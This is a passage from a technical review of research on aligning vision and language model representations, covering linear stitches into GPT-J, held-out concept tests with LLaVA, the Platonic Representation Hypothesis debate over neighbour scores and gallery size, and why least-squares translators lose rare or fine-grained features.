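Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, joined several image encoders to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters trained only on text. They trained one linear layer to convert an encoder's output into vectors of the kind GPT-J makes from tokens before its first layer, put these in front of the words "A picture of", and let GPT-J continue the text. With CLIP's image encoder, the layer converts 144 vectors per picture, one for each cell of a 12-by-12 grid, from 3,072 dimensions to 4,096. Training on three million captioned web images changed only the layer's weights, of which there are about 12.6 million. The result is a stitch fitted by task-loss matching, with GPT-J as the receiver.

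They compared encoders whose training had used different amounts of language. BEIT was trained to fill in hidden patches of images, NFRN50 (a ResNet) to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and CLIP to match photographs with captions. The caption score in the table, CIDEr-D, is higher when a caption shares more informative words with captions that people wrote. The questions are about a picture's content, and GPT-J received four worked examples first.

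| Image encoder | Help from language | Caption score | Questions answered correctly (%) | Animals named correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFRN50, untrained | none | 5.0 | 37.4 | 0.4 |
| BEIT | none | 18.9 | 31.7 | 13 |
| NFRN50 | class labels | 28.5 | 39.2 | 43 |
| BEIT, further trained on labels | class labels | 45.3 | – | – |
| CLIP | captions | 43.9 | 40.3 | 59 |

Freezing both models did not lower the caption score. When Merullo and colleagues also trained CLIP's encoder and added trainable layers inside GPT-J, the score was 38.7. The results on answering questions about images are less impressive, because GPT-J gets 37.0% right with no picture. CLIP's vectors raise that by about three points, and BEIT's lower it.

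The encoders also differ in architecture and in how many vectors they supply (2 for NFRN50, 144 for CLIP and 196 for BEIT), so the ranking isn't a clean test of language supervision. The two BEIT rows are a clean test because they share the same design, and further training on labelled photographs more than doubled the caption score. That training taught BEIT to separate pictures wherever English has separate nouns, but it taught BEIT nothing about the words themselves, because the network receives each label as an arbitrary class number.

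BEIT, which was trained without labels, mostly transferred coarse properties. Captions generated from its vectors often named something related to the object in the picture, such as a different vehicle. Linear classifiers trained directly on BEIT's vectors were also worse at fine distinctions than those trained on the other encoders' vectors. Part of the loss therefore occurs before translation, because BEIT's vectors make these distinctions harder to extract.

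Merullo and colleagues argue that BEIT nevertheless transfers visual properties about as well as the other encoders. When a caption named the wrong animal, that animal's taxonomic similarity to the right one was about the same for all three trained encoders (0.80 to 0.81, where 1 is the maximum). But the fifty animals in this test are all mammals, which are fairly close to each other in such a taxonomy. BEIT's own vectors provide stronger evidence, because they cluster by features such as habitat and flippers.

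GPT-J can also make the translation look better than it is. If the translated vectors indicate a beach, it may add a sandcastle to the caption because text about beaches often mentions sandcastles. Given Smith and colleagues' colour-to-digit stitches, good captions may also mean only that the encoder separates the classes well, which training on labels helps it do. Testing the map on concepts that were not used to fit it is more informative.

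### Finding the names of unseen concepts

In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) tested linear maps from fourteen vision models into fourteen language models. They represented each concept in a vision model by the average vector of at least 100 photographs, and in a language model by the average vector of its name in Wikipedia sentences. They fitted a rotation from the vision vectors to the language vectors on 70% of the concepts, then used it to search for the names of the rest among 79,059 words and phrases. Because the vision models had trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, the main test excluded those classes and used other concepts from the larger ImageNet collection.

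The best pairing was a 152-layer ResNet with OPT, a 30-billion-parameter language model. The right name was among the 100 nearest candidates for 64.1% of concepts. Guessing would give 0.15%, and a rotation between shuffled versions of one language model gave 0.11%. Another control, which replaced the word vectors with only each word's length and frequency, gave 0.6%. MAE, a vision model trained without labels, reached about 56% with OPT, so the agreement doesn't depend on labels, though labels seem to help here too.

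The exact name ranked first for only about one concept in twenty, and the nearest candidates also included words with unrelated meanings. For pictures of a royal palm, the 100 nearest include "coconut palm" and "palm tree", but also "palazzo", "palatinate" and "palmtop". OPT's vectors apparently encode information about spelling that photographs don't contain, probably because the tokenizer splits these words into shared pieces.

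Results were much worse for some kinds of concept than for others. The table shows the percentage of names found among the 100 nearest candidates for the best pairing. "Spread" is the average cosine distance between the individual vectors averaged for a concept.

| Property of the concept | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of meanings of the name (1, 2–3, 4 or more) | 57.2 | 39.6 | 25.4 |
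| Spread of the name's vectors across sentences | 67.6 | 65.1 | 43.7 |
| Spread of the photographs' vectors | 70.5 | 63.4 | 58.4 |
| Frequency of the name in Wikipedia | 64.0 | 56.1 | 24.7 |

Names with many meanings are hard because averaging a name's vector over many sentences mixes its meanings, while the photographs of a class show only one. The averaged vector for "crane", for example, mixes the bird with the machine. The language model gives the two senses different vectors in context, so this failure comes from averaging and is weak evidence about whether the models agree. The poor result for common names may have the same cause, since common words tend to have more meanings. That result is also based on only about 97 names per test.

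The rotation extended less well to other parts of speech. Li and colleagues used a smaller set of 1,690 words for this, so that guessing puts the right word in the top ten about 0.6% of the time. A rotation fitted on nouns, adjectives and verbs together got 51.7% of held-out words into the top ten. A rotation fitted on the same number of nouns alone got 22.9% of adjectives and 13.8% of verbs. (The mixed test included nouns, which are probably easier, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.)

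### Different similarities

Gideoni and colleagues measured the disagreement between vision and language models directly, using the photographs and captions of COCO. For two photographs x and y, they compare the cosine similarity of the photographs in a vision model with that of the captions in a text model:

difference = √( average over pairs of ( cos_vision(x, y) − cos_text(x, y) )² ).

One pair of captions about small birds on branches has a cosine of 0.97, while the photographs have a cosine of −0.06. In another case, two views of a city have a cosine of 0.96 and their captions only 0.44. The two cosines differ by more than 0.4 for about 2% of pairs. The next table gives the overall difference, relative to the difference between two text models:

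| Models compared | Relative difference |
|---|---|
| Two text models | 1.0 |
| Two vision models | 1.3 |
| Vision model and text model | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder | 2.9 |
| Vision model and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |
| Text model and CLIP's text encoder | 11.2 |

The largest differences are within a modality, between CLIP's encoders and the others, although Gideoni and colleagues interpret the 3.3 as a gap between the modalities. CLIP's vectors are probably crowded together, as gte's are, and this measure counts the resulting higher cosines as disagreement even if both models rank all pairs identically. The baseline also favors the modality explanation, because the two models compared in each modality are a larger and a smaller version of the same design. Text models from different developers would probably differ more.

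In absolute terms, the difference is about 0.05 between the text models and 0.17 between the vision model and the text model. A difference of 0.17 rules out an exact rotation but preserves most broad comparisons, such as whether a cat is more like a dog or a lorry. CLIP's image and text encoders differ by nearly as much, and people routinely use them to match pictures with captions.

### Missing analogies

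The second measurement tests analogies, which an exact linear map has to preserve. Gideoni and colleagues started from a standard list of word analogies, such as Paris : France :: London : UK, and downloaded about five to ten images from Wikimedia Commons for each word. This gave 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts. For each analogy A : B :: C : D, they computed B − A + C and checked whether D was among the ten concepts nearest to the result. Every text model succeeded more than 75% of the time and every vision model less than 45%, compared with 1.3% for guessing.

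Some of this gap is inevitable, since the concepts include "unreasonable" and "smartest", which no photograph shows plainly. But the small number of images probably widens it. Suppose the vector for a single photograph typically lies at a distance of 1 from the average of endless photographs of the concept. The average of n photographs then lies about 1/√n away, which is 0.45 for five and 0.32 for ten. B − A + C combines three such errors, so its error is √3 times as large, or between 0.55 and 0.77. With 100 images per concept, as in the rotation experiment by Li and colleagues, it would be 0.17. The text models have no error of this kind, because each word has one fixed vector.

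The images are also unrepresentative in places. Gideoni and colleagues display the images for a random sample of concepts. All five photographs of Oman are credited to "Chief, National Guard Bureau", and four of the five of Wichita come from one photographer. More photographs from the same sources wouldn't improve these averages much. Recomputing the scores with fewer images per concept would show how strongly they depend on the number of images, and so how much of the gap a larger collection might close.

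CLIP's encoders came closest to the other modality. Its text encoders did worst among the text models, and its image encoders did best among the vision models. Training on image-text pairs seems to have pulled the two kinds of encoder towards each other, although the same noise affected CLIP's image encoders and the other vision models.

### Leaving a concept out of the paired data

Gideoni and colleagues then tested how the mismatch affects a working system. They removed a concept from the data used to connect a vision model to a language model, while ensuring that both models had already learned it. If the connection relies on structure the two models share, the combined system should still recognise the concept.

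The small version connected a frozen vision transformer to the frozen language model GPT-2 small and trained only linear layers on COCO. One system wrote captions, and another matched pictures with texts. The five held-out concepts were zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella and toothbrush. The training data excluded every pair whose caption contained the concept's word or whose picture CLIP judged likely to show the object. Both systems were tested on about 100 photographs of each concept. A caption counted as correct if it contained the word, and the matching system had to pick the right text from 1,000, one for each ImageNet class.

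The large version used the design of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a system that can discuss images, but replaced the usual CLIP encoder with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Gideoni and colleagues trained three such models, leaving out a different five of fifteen concepts each time. Here they also slightly adjusted the language model through a small set of added weights.

| System | Concepts left out (%) | Full paired data (%) |
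|---|---|---|
| Matching, small | 3.8 (0.2–9.2) | 81.0 (47.3–99.4) |
| Captioning, small | 1.2 (0.0–3.0) | 84.0 (57.9–98.6) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5 (11.9–32.8) | 87.3 (80.0–94.1) |

The brackets give 95% intervals, which are wide because there are so few concepts, but the two columns don't overlap in any row.

Both models had the concepts. The concepts are all ImageNet classes, which the vision models classify accurately, and after training, LLaVA's language model could still answer questions such as "What is a zebra?" from text alone. More flexible connections didn't help. Captioning reached 2.0% with a small nonlinear network and 2.2% with an attention layer.

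In its wrong answers, LLaVA described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, an umbrella as a colourful kite, and one zebra as "a black and white striped giraffe". For the zebra, the translator had evidently passed on information about the stripes and the kind of animal, but nothing that pointed the language model to the word "zebra".

As a simplified example, suppose the vision model has one coordinate for a horse-like shape, one for stripes, and one that only zebras activate. A horse is then (1, 0, 0), a striped shirt (0, 1, 0) and a zebra (1, 1, 1). If the paired data contain horses and striped shirts but no zebras, the third coordinate is always 0 during training, so the data don't determine the translator's weights for it. If those weights are near zero, the translator maps a zebra to roughly horse plus stripes. This works only if the language model's vector for "zebra" is close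 to that sum. If the language model also has a separate zebra direction, the translator can't learn it without an example.

An answer such as "striped giraffe" requires some generalisation, so the experiment doesn't show that the connection memorises everything, but the scoring gives no credit for such answers. Li and colleagues' rotation also ranked the exact name first for only about one unseen concept in twenty, yet ranked it among the 100 nearest for most concepts. The rotation had thousands of concepts to learn from, while COCO labels only 80 kinds of object, so a translator fitted on COCO has far fewer examples of how the two spaces correspond.

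Gideoni and colleagues' results suggest that an adapter may be able to repair this failure, at least for common objects, although they think none can. The first version of the filter missed captions that spelled "toothbrush" as two words, and the roughly 20 pairs that slipped through made the large models detect toothbrushes much more often. The improvement from so few examples is further evidence that the two models arrange the same information differently, and that the translator has to learn some concepts separately.

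Similar leaks may explain why LLaVA did better than the small systems. Its detection rate roughly halved with a stricter image filter, though such a filter also removes more pictures that merely resemble the concept, which could lower the rate without any leak. LLaVA's longer answers don't explain the difference. When Gideoni and colleagues asked it to name only the main object in at most eight tokens, it still got 19.6% right, so it wasn't just listing objects likely to be in the scene, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom.

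### Thirty-seven vision models in LLaVA

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether misalignment also matters for concepts that the paired data do contain. They trained 37 LLaVA models whose vision encoders had the same design but different training, and measured each encoder's alignment with the language model by the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score. Models with better-aligned encoders tended to do better on four benchmarks that collect known failures of such systems, such as miscounting the legs on a three-legged chicken or choosing the wrong one of two captions that differ in word order. On two benchmarks that mainly require reasoning about shapes or space, the correlation between alignment and performance was close to zero, so the better-aligned encoders don't seem to be better at everything.

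But 26 of the 37 encoders are further-trained versions of standard models, including some specialized for chest X-rays, facial emotions and pictures of bedrooms. Such narrow training could damage an encoder's general vision, which would lower both its alignment and its benchmark scores without one causing the other. Many of the encoders also share a starting point, so they aren't 37 independent cases. The reasoning benchmarks are only a partial control, because if they are too hard for all the models, nothing will correlate with their scores. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that improving alignment reduces the failures.

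### Matching pictures and words without pairs

Li and colleagues tried three methods of matching pictures with words without paired examples, using only how vision and language models arrange concepts. All three failed. Unrelated arrangements would make such matching impossible, but the researchers suspected that the search was at fault, because the methods could recover the right rotation when they started from a moderately disturbed version of it.

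Later work supports this suspicion. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, looked for the pairing of images and words that makes the distances among the images agree best with the distances among the words. They tested many vision and language models on four datasets and found that this blind matching works in many cases with small sets of classes. They also built an image classifier that used no labelled images and did better than chance.

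These results are compatible with those of Gideoni and colleagues. Ten classes allow 3.6 million pairings, so finding the correct one isn't trivial, but it only has to fit better than the others, and the distances can still differ a good deal. Schnaus and colleagues also developed a way to select sets of classes that are likely to match, so their best cases aren't typical of arbitrary concepts. GeoWarP later matched photographs with captions without this selection, but made many errors.

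### Encoders that learned together

A rotation did remarkably well in Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues (2026), in *DuoJEPA*. They worked with chest radiographs paired with radiologists' reports, and with optical satellite images paired with radar images of the same place. After training, they fitted a rotation between the two encoders' spaces and checked how often the true partner was among the ten nearest candidates:

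| Pairs | Candidates | First → second (%) | Second → first (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiograph, report | 202 | 77.2 | 79.7 | 5.0 |
| Optical, radar | 4,000 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 0.25 |

Without the rotation, retrieval was at chance, so the encoders did not already share the same coordinates. An unrestricted linear map did about as well as the rotation. At first sight, this is strong evidence that separate modalities lead to the same arrangement.

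Gokmen and colleagues trained the encoders together. Each encoder had its own self-supervised task and a translator into the other's space, and the translation loss updated both the encoders and the translators. The encoders could therefore learn representations that were easy to translate. When the researchers stopped the loss from updating the receiving encoder, average retrieval for radiographs and reports fell from between 77% and 80% to 43%.

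They also trained the two satellite encoders separately, for a fifth as long as the final models. A rotation then found the matching image in only 7.1% of cases from optical to radar and 11.4% from radar to optical, compared with 70.4% and 69.5% for jointly trained encoders after the same amount of training. An unrestricted linear map between the separate encoders reached 31.7% and 27.8%, more than a hundred times chance, so they still had something in common. This control is a single run with one other setting changed, but the difference is far too large to be explained by the usual variation between runs. They ran no such control for radiographs and reports, the only pair that involves language.

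The satellite images also show that translation can work equally well in both directions for retrieval but better in one direction for classification. Gokmen and colleagues trained a land-cover classifier on one sensor's vectors and tested it on vectors translated from the other sensor. Translated optical vectors closed 98% of the performance gap between untranslated optical vectors and real radar vectors. Translated radar vectors closed only 75% of the corresponding gap, even though DuoJEPA's translators found the right partner about equally often in both directions (77.3% and 79.2%). Optical images probably contain more information about land cover than radar images do.

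## Whether stronger models and fuller captions close the gap between vision and language

Vision and language models might disagree because they are still too weak, or because captions leave out much of what a photograph shows. In the first case the gap should shrink as models improve, and in the second as captions get fuller. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly by comparing how the two kinds of model arrange the same image-caption pairs rather than by fitting a translator and testing it on held-out concepts. The comparison scores indicate how much common structure a translator could use, but only indirectly how well it would work.

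### The trend reported in 2024

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions from WIT, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia. For each pairing of a vision model with a language model, they computed the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, with k = 10, at every pair of layers and kept the highest. The better a language model predicted web text, the more it agreed with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Stronger vision models also agreed more with language models.

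The scores reached only 0.16, meaning that on average 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both models, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement. They had first tried CKA, which showed a much weaker trend. They set it aside because it also counts comparisons that may not matter, such as how similar an orange is to Bill Gates.

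They also gave a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Imagine a world of discrete events in which every modality records each event in its own code, one to one. Many models learn by telling pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. The ideal model of this kind gives two observations a and b the dot product

f(a)·f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ) + constant,

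where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing a and b close together, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of seeing each one at all. If lightning and thunder occur together 20 times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is about 3.0. Recoding the events doesn't change how often they occur together, so a model of pictures and a model of words arrive at the same logarithms. The constants may differ, but they cancel when we compute distances. A rotation and a shift would therefore translate one model into the other exactly.

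The argument fails when a code gives two events the same label, as the caption "green" does for many shades. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this, doubting that language can convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse or that an image can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggested that the information the two inputs share and the capacity of each model limit how far agreement can rise. As a first test, they had a language model summarise detailed image descriptions at several lengths, and the longer summaries gave higher agreement scores.

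### Correcting the scores for chance

Stronger models are usually wider, and width alone raises CKA. For two unrelated sets of random vectors, each with d independent coordinates of equal variance, CKA over n inputs is about

d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for 1,024 coordinates and 0.8 for 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with width. The neighbour score's chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width.

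In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the 2024 comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models and corrected every score by shuffling the captions. If s is the raw score and τ is the value that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

Calibration turns a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52 into 0.17. It also lowered the correlation between CKA and the strength of the language model from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of vectors remain after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour score, it stayed at about 0.85.

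So the evidence that overall geometry converges largely disappeared, but the evidence that neighbours converge survived. Even among near neighbours, though, distances differed between models. For example, cat, dog and horse could lie at positions 0, 1 and 3 in one model and 0, 1 and 9 in another, with each animal still having the same nearest neighbour. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker conjecture, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that capable models converge on which items are near each other but not necessarily on how far apart they are.

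*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* suggests that the failure to converge is in distances, at any scale, rather than in large-scale structure as such. It introduces a score for how items connect across the whole dataset which, like the neighbour score, ignores exact distances. After calibration, this score also rises with model strength, and the trend flattens only as the comparison requires closer agreement on distances. A rotation preserves distances, so this result seems to conflict with the rotations that Murphy and Brostow fitted between language models and image classifiers. However, they compared the directions that raise particular outputs, not the activations themselves, and their rotations were only approximate.

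### Larger galleries

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues argue that the neighbour score of 2024 captured only coarse agreement. The score compared ten neighbours from a gallery of 1,024, or roughly the nearest 1%. If nothing in so small a gallery closely resembles a photograph of a sports car, both models may pick the same other vehicle. With millions of candidates, both can find a closer match but no longer agree, because the vision model picks a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

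To measure the effect, they kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and enlarged the gallery, first to a million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. They removed duplicates that would have made matching trivial. For DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. But when they increased k with the gallery so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the score stayed about the same.

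Among a million candidates, stronger language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 on the 10 nearest neighbours, but they did on the 10,000 nearest. The "local" agreement that survived calibration may therefore also be coarse, because Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, which is about the same proportion as 10,000 among a million.

A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for a gallery of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so a score far above chance shows only that the representations share something. They support this by comparing models within one modality. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA had the same nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of queries at every gallery size up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 for 35% to 45%. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which come from different families,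 agreed less. As the gallery grew, the score at k = 1 fell by at most half within a modality, compared with about fiftyfold across modalities.

These comparisons set a demanding standard. The figures from 35% to 62% come from models that share a design, and within a modality both models also receive the same input. A vision model receives a photograph, while a language model receives only a caption of it. If the caption names only the make of a car and the gallery holds a thousand cars of that make, the caption can't determine which is nearest to the photograph, however similar the two models are. A fairer ceiling would come from comparing a language model with itself on two sets of captions written independently for the same photographs.

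Koepke and colleagues tested whether poor captions explain why the scores fall as the gallery grows. They had Gemini, a Google model, describe each of the million Wikipedia images, in 478 words on average. These captions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew. The fall also persisted when the researchers chose the best layers afresh at each gallery size, and when they used larger models or models from other families. They saw the same pattern when they compared language models with video and audio encoders, in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

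The same paper demonstrates another weakness of the neighbour score. In real collections, one caption may fit many images. The test used a dataset with 12 generated images for each caption and added these images to the gallery step by step. The score at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA and RSA hardly changed. Other pictures made from the same caption had filled the image model's list of neighbours, but the language model had only one copy of that caption, so its neighbours were different captions. In this case, the fall gives no information about how similar the models are.

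### How much fuller captions help

CKA and RSA also stayed stable as galleries grew, so Koepke and colleagues used them to test the effect of caption length. They had Gemini write captions for ImageNet's validation images, ranging from one sentence of fewer than 15 words to more than 1,000 words. They then compared DINOv2 with 12 language models and corrected all the scores for chance. They used the agreement between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models as ceilings for the vision-language scores.

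Fuller captions helped at first. Agreement across modalities then stopped rising at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement within either modality. How far below depends on the measure:

| Comparison | Agreement across modalities, as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA on class averages | about 84% |
| RSA among images of one class | 77–85% |
| RSA on all images | 51–58% |

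CKA scores higher than RSA on all images because the few directions with the most variance dominate it. Koepke and colleagues checked this by keeping only the largest directions in each model. With the top three, which accounted for about 30% of the variance and 80% of the weight in CKA, RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. Adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. The same procedure lowered agreement between models of the same modality by at most 0.02, so the smaller directions are more than noise, and models share them within a modality but not across modalities.

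Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure but organise fine structure differently. Their within-class result complicates this. Within a class, the distinctions are fine, such as whether one photograph of a heron resembles a second heron more than a third, yet agreement between the models reaches 77% to 85% of the ceiling, compared with 51% to 58% for all images.

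In the comparison of all images, which uses 15 from each of 1,000 classes, fewer than one pair in a thousand comes from a single class. The score therefore depends mostly on how the models compare images of different classes, such as whether a particular heron is closer to a particular canoe or to a particular bus. Averaging the images of each class removes the details of single photographs, and agreement then rises to 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The models therefore seem to disagree most about individual images of different kinds of thing, perhaps because a shared background or pose counts for more in one model than in the other. The percentages also depend on their ceilings, because the same cross-modal score is a larger share of the ceiling if two vision models agree less about images within a class.

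It is also unclear why the gain from fuller captions stops. Koepke and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to organisation rather than missing information, since language models agree closely with one another about the long captions. But they represent each caption by averaging its token vectors. In a 750-word description, a phrase about the heron's bent leg barely changes that average. All the language models would lose the detail in the same way, so they would still agree with one another. Comparing each image with separate vectors for the sentences of its description would help distinguish these explanations.

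Caption quality clearly mattered for the original experiment. The Wikipedia captions behind the 2024 trend were poor enough to lower agreement even between language models. Two language models from different families reached an RSA of only 0.75 on those captions, compared with 0.92 or more for pairs of language models on Gemini's captions.

### Whether newer language models continue the trend

Koepke and colleagues also asked whether the trend had continued since 2024. They fitted a straight line to 19 language models from the earlier work, predicting agreement with DINOv2 from performance on a benchmark, and applied it to 36 newer models. They used the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and k = 10. An R² below 0 means that the line predicts worse than guessing the newer models' average agreement for each of them.

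| Benchmark | What it tests | R², earlier models | R², newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | logic | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The old trend line doesn't hold on the four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. It still holds to some extent on Wikitext and HellaSwag, which are closer to what language models learn in training, though many recent models score near the top on both. Further training on instructions or reasoning doesn't explain the change, because recent models without that training also depart from the line.

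R² can be negative even while agreement is still rising. Suppose the line predicts scores of 0.15, 0.17 and 0.19 for three new models, and they reach 0.13, 0.14 and 0.15. The strongest model still agrees most with vision, but R² is −13.5. Better evidence for a plateau is that most of the recent models that are stronger than the best earlier one score no higher than it did. Koepke and colleagues also fitted smooth curves to CKA and RSA, and the curves flatten over the range of the recent models.

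*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, a reply from November 2026, argues that the captions are at fault. It compares DINOv3, a newer vision model, with 21 language models on several datasets, again using 1,024 pairs and k = 10. The correlation between agreement and MMLU performance was 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of photographs with long descriptions written by people, 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions, and 0.26 on CC3M, a set of web images with short generated captions. For ARC, the correlation on DOCCI was 0.73. For GSM8K, there was no clear correlation on any dataset, perhaps because arithmetic has little to do with anything visible.

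Length alone doesn't explain DOCCI's advantage. When a language model shortened the descriptions, aiming for about a tenth of their original length, the correlation with MMLU was still 0.59. In the paper's printed example, the shortest version keeps about a fifth of the words (35 of about 177), so the cut may have been milder than intended.

The reply's correlations are quite uncertain. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.85, and a correlation of 0.26 has one of about −0.2 to 0.6. The intervals overlap, but the difference between the correlations is somewhat more certain than the overlap suggests because both use the same models. More importantly, the 21 models include old ones, such as BLOOMZ and early versions of Llama. A correlation across old and new models can be high even if the newest have stopped improving. So the reply's results on Wikipedia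 captions are compatible with the plateau that Koepke and colleagues found there, and its results on DOCCI don't rule out a plateau among the strongest models.

The reply also reports that agreement is strongest in the models' later layers, though never in the last one. On the Wikipedia pairs, the best match was between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, with a score of 0.143. The language models' activations have between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions, and reducing them to about 100 preserved most of the agreement. This is consistent with the three directions that Koepke and colleagues found. Three numbers may be enough to sort most pairs of images into more and less similar, but picking an item's ten nearest neighbours out of a thousand takes finer information.

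Even with good captions, a large gap remains. Pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored just above 0.3 on both DOCCI and COCO, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. The pairs did slightly better than CLIP's image and text encoders, which scored 0.29 on DOCCI and 0.32 on COCO. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer model trained on images and text together, reached 0.45 and 0.41.

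The neighbour score shouldn't be treated as a measure of translation, since a low score doesn't mean that translation must fail. CLIP scores low, although it was trained to match images with text. That training doesn't require the neighbours of a picture to match the neighbours of its caption. SigLIP 2, trained for the same task, scored only 0.08 on the Wikipedia pairs, below the pair DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, which had never been trained together. Yin and colleagues' linear maps put the right caption near the top on average, although the encoders they joined were far from having the same geometry.

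### An experiment that could decide the dispute

Both sides find that separately trained vision and language models agree far more than they would by chance, and that fuller captions increase the agreement. Both also find that these models still agree much less than models of the same modality do. They agree that the score is stable when the neighbourhood covers a fixed share of the gallery. The reply checked this only for galleries of 102 to 1,024 pairs, so it provides no evidence about the fine distinctions tested by a gallery of millions.

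Koepke and colleagues and the reply to them still disagree about whether language models move closer to vision models as they get stronger. This is partly because they changed different things. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the gallery and added newer models, but tested the newer models on 1,024 noisy Wikipedia captions. The reply improved the captions but kept the gallery small. The choice of benchmark also matters. Neither side finds that the trend holds on GSM8K. On MMLU and ARC, the reply finds a clear correlation, while Koepke and colleagues find that the prediction fails.

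An experiment could vary captions and gallery size together. Koepke and colleagues already have detailed captions for a million Wikipedia images. They could run all 55 language models on these, with k fixed at 10 and galleries growing from 1,024 to a million, and analyze the newer models separately from the older ones. The experiment should also include several vision models of increasing strength, because using only DINOv2 might limit the agreement measured. A second set of captions, written independently for the same images, would provide a ceiling on the agreement any model could reach through text.

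If the newer models' scores still rose with capability in the largest gallery, noisy captions would have hidden real convergence on fine detail. If the scores rose only in the small gallery, stronger models would be converging only on broad categories. If two independent sets of captions agreed with each other no better than captions agree with images, most of the remaining gap would come from what people and captioning models leave out, and stronger language models couldn't close it.

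The same models should also be tested directly on translation, by fitting an affine map on matched pairs for each language model and measuring how often it picks the right caption from among captions of very similar images. If the models converge on fine detail, accuracy should rise as the language models get stronger. If accuracy rose while the neighbour scores stayed flat, the models' representations would be gaining shared information without becoming more similar in structure, and a trained translator could use that information even where an unpaired search would fail.

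## Rare and fine-grained concepts

A translator can score well on average and still fail to translate rare concepts. If such concepts make up 1% of the test items and the translator gets all of them wrong, top-1 accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. The usual way of fitting translators makes these failures likely, because a rare concept contributes almost nothing to the training loss.

### What squared error rewards

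Suppose that a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, and that it then adds a vector of squared length m to the receiver's activation. A translator that leaves the feature out makes an extra squared error of m on those tokens and none on the others, so its average error rises by

p × m.

A feature might be active on one token in 100,000 with a squared length of 100, in a space whose total variance is also 100. On the tokens where it appears, the feature is about as large as everything else combined, but leaving it out adds only 0.001 to the average squared error. That is 0.001% of the total variance, so R² changes in the fifth decimal place.

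A tiny share of the loss doesn't have to mean a bad fit. With unlimited data, ordinary least squares would still translate the feature correctly, because doing so lowers the loss a little and costs nothing. The trouble starts when something outweighs the small gain. Ridge regression, a common protection against overfitting, adds a penalty of λ times the squared weights to the average squared error. For a sender direction with variance s and correct weight w, it picks the weight v that minimises

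s(v − w)² + λv², which gives v = w × s / (s + λ).

With λ = 0.01, a direction with variance 1 keeps 99% of its correct weight. If the rare feature is the same size in the sender and has a direction to itself, that direction has variance 0.001 and keeps only 9%. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because plain gradient descent needs about a thousand times as many steps to learn this direction as one with variance 1.

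The translator also needs examples of a feature to learn to translate it. Chen and colleagues fitted their GPT-2 stitches on up to 92 million tokens, where a feature that occurs about once per 100,000 tokens would appear about 920 times. Vitenko fitted his maps on about 46,700 positions, where the same feature would probably not appear at all.

An autoencoder, however, may find tens of thousands of features in a space of 768 dimensions, so most of their directions overlap. The translator then treats a rare feature as a mixture of common ones, like the zebra made of a horse and stripes, and the translation is correct only if the receiving network represents the feature as the same mixture.

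A concept is rare if it is seldom active, and fine-grained if it separates near neighbours, such as two variants of one aircraft. A fine-grained feature may be active often but small. If it is active on a tenth of all tokens with a squared length of 0.01, losing it adds only 0.001 to the error. Collecting more text about a rare concept raises its share of the loss, but more text of the same kind does little for a small feature that is already common. Testing rare concepts requires test items that include them, while testing fine distinctions requires a gallery that contains close alternatives.

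### Structural and semantic features

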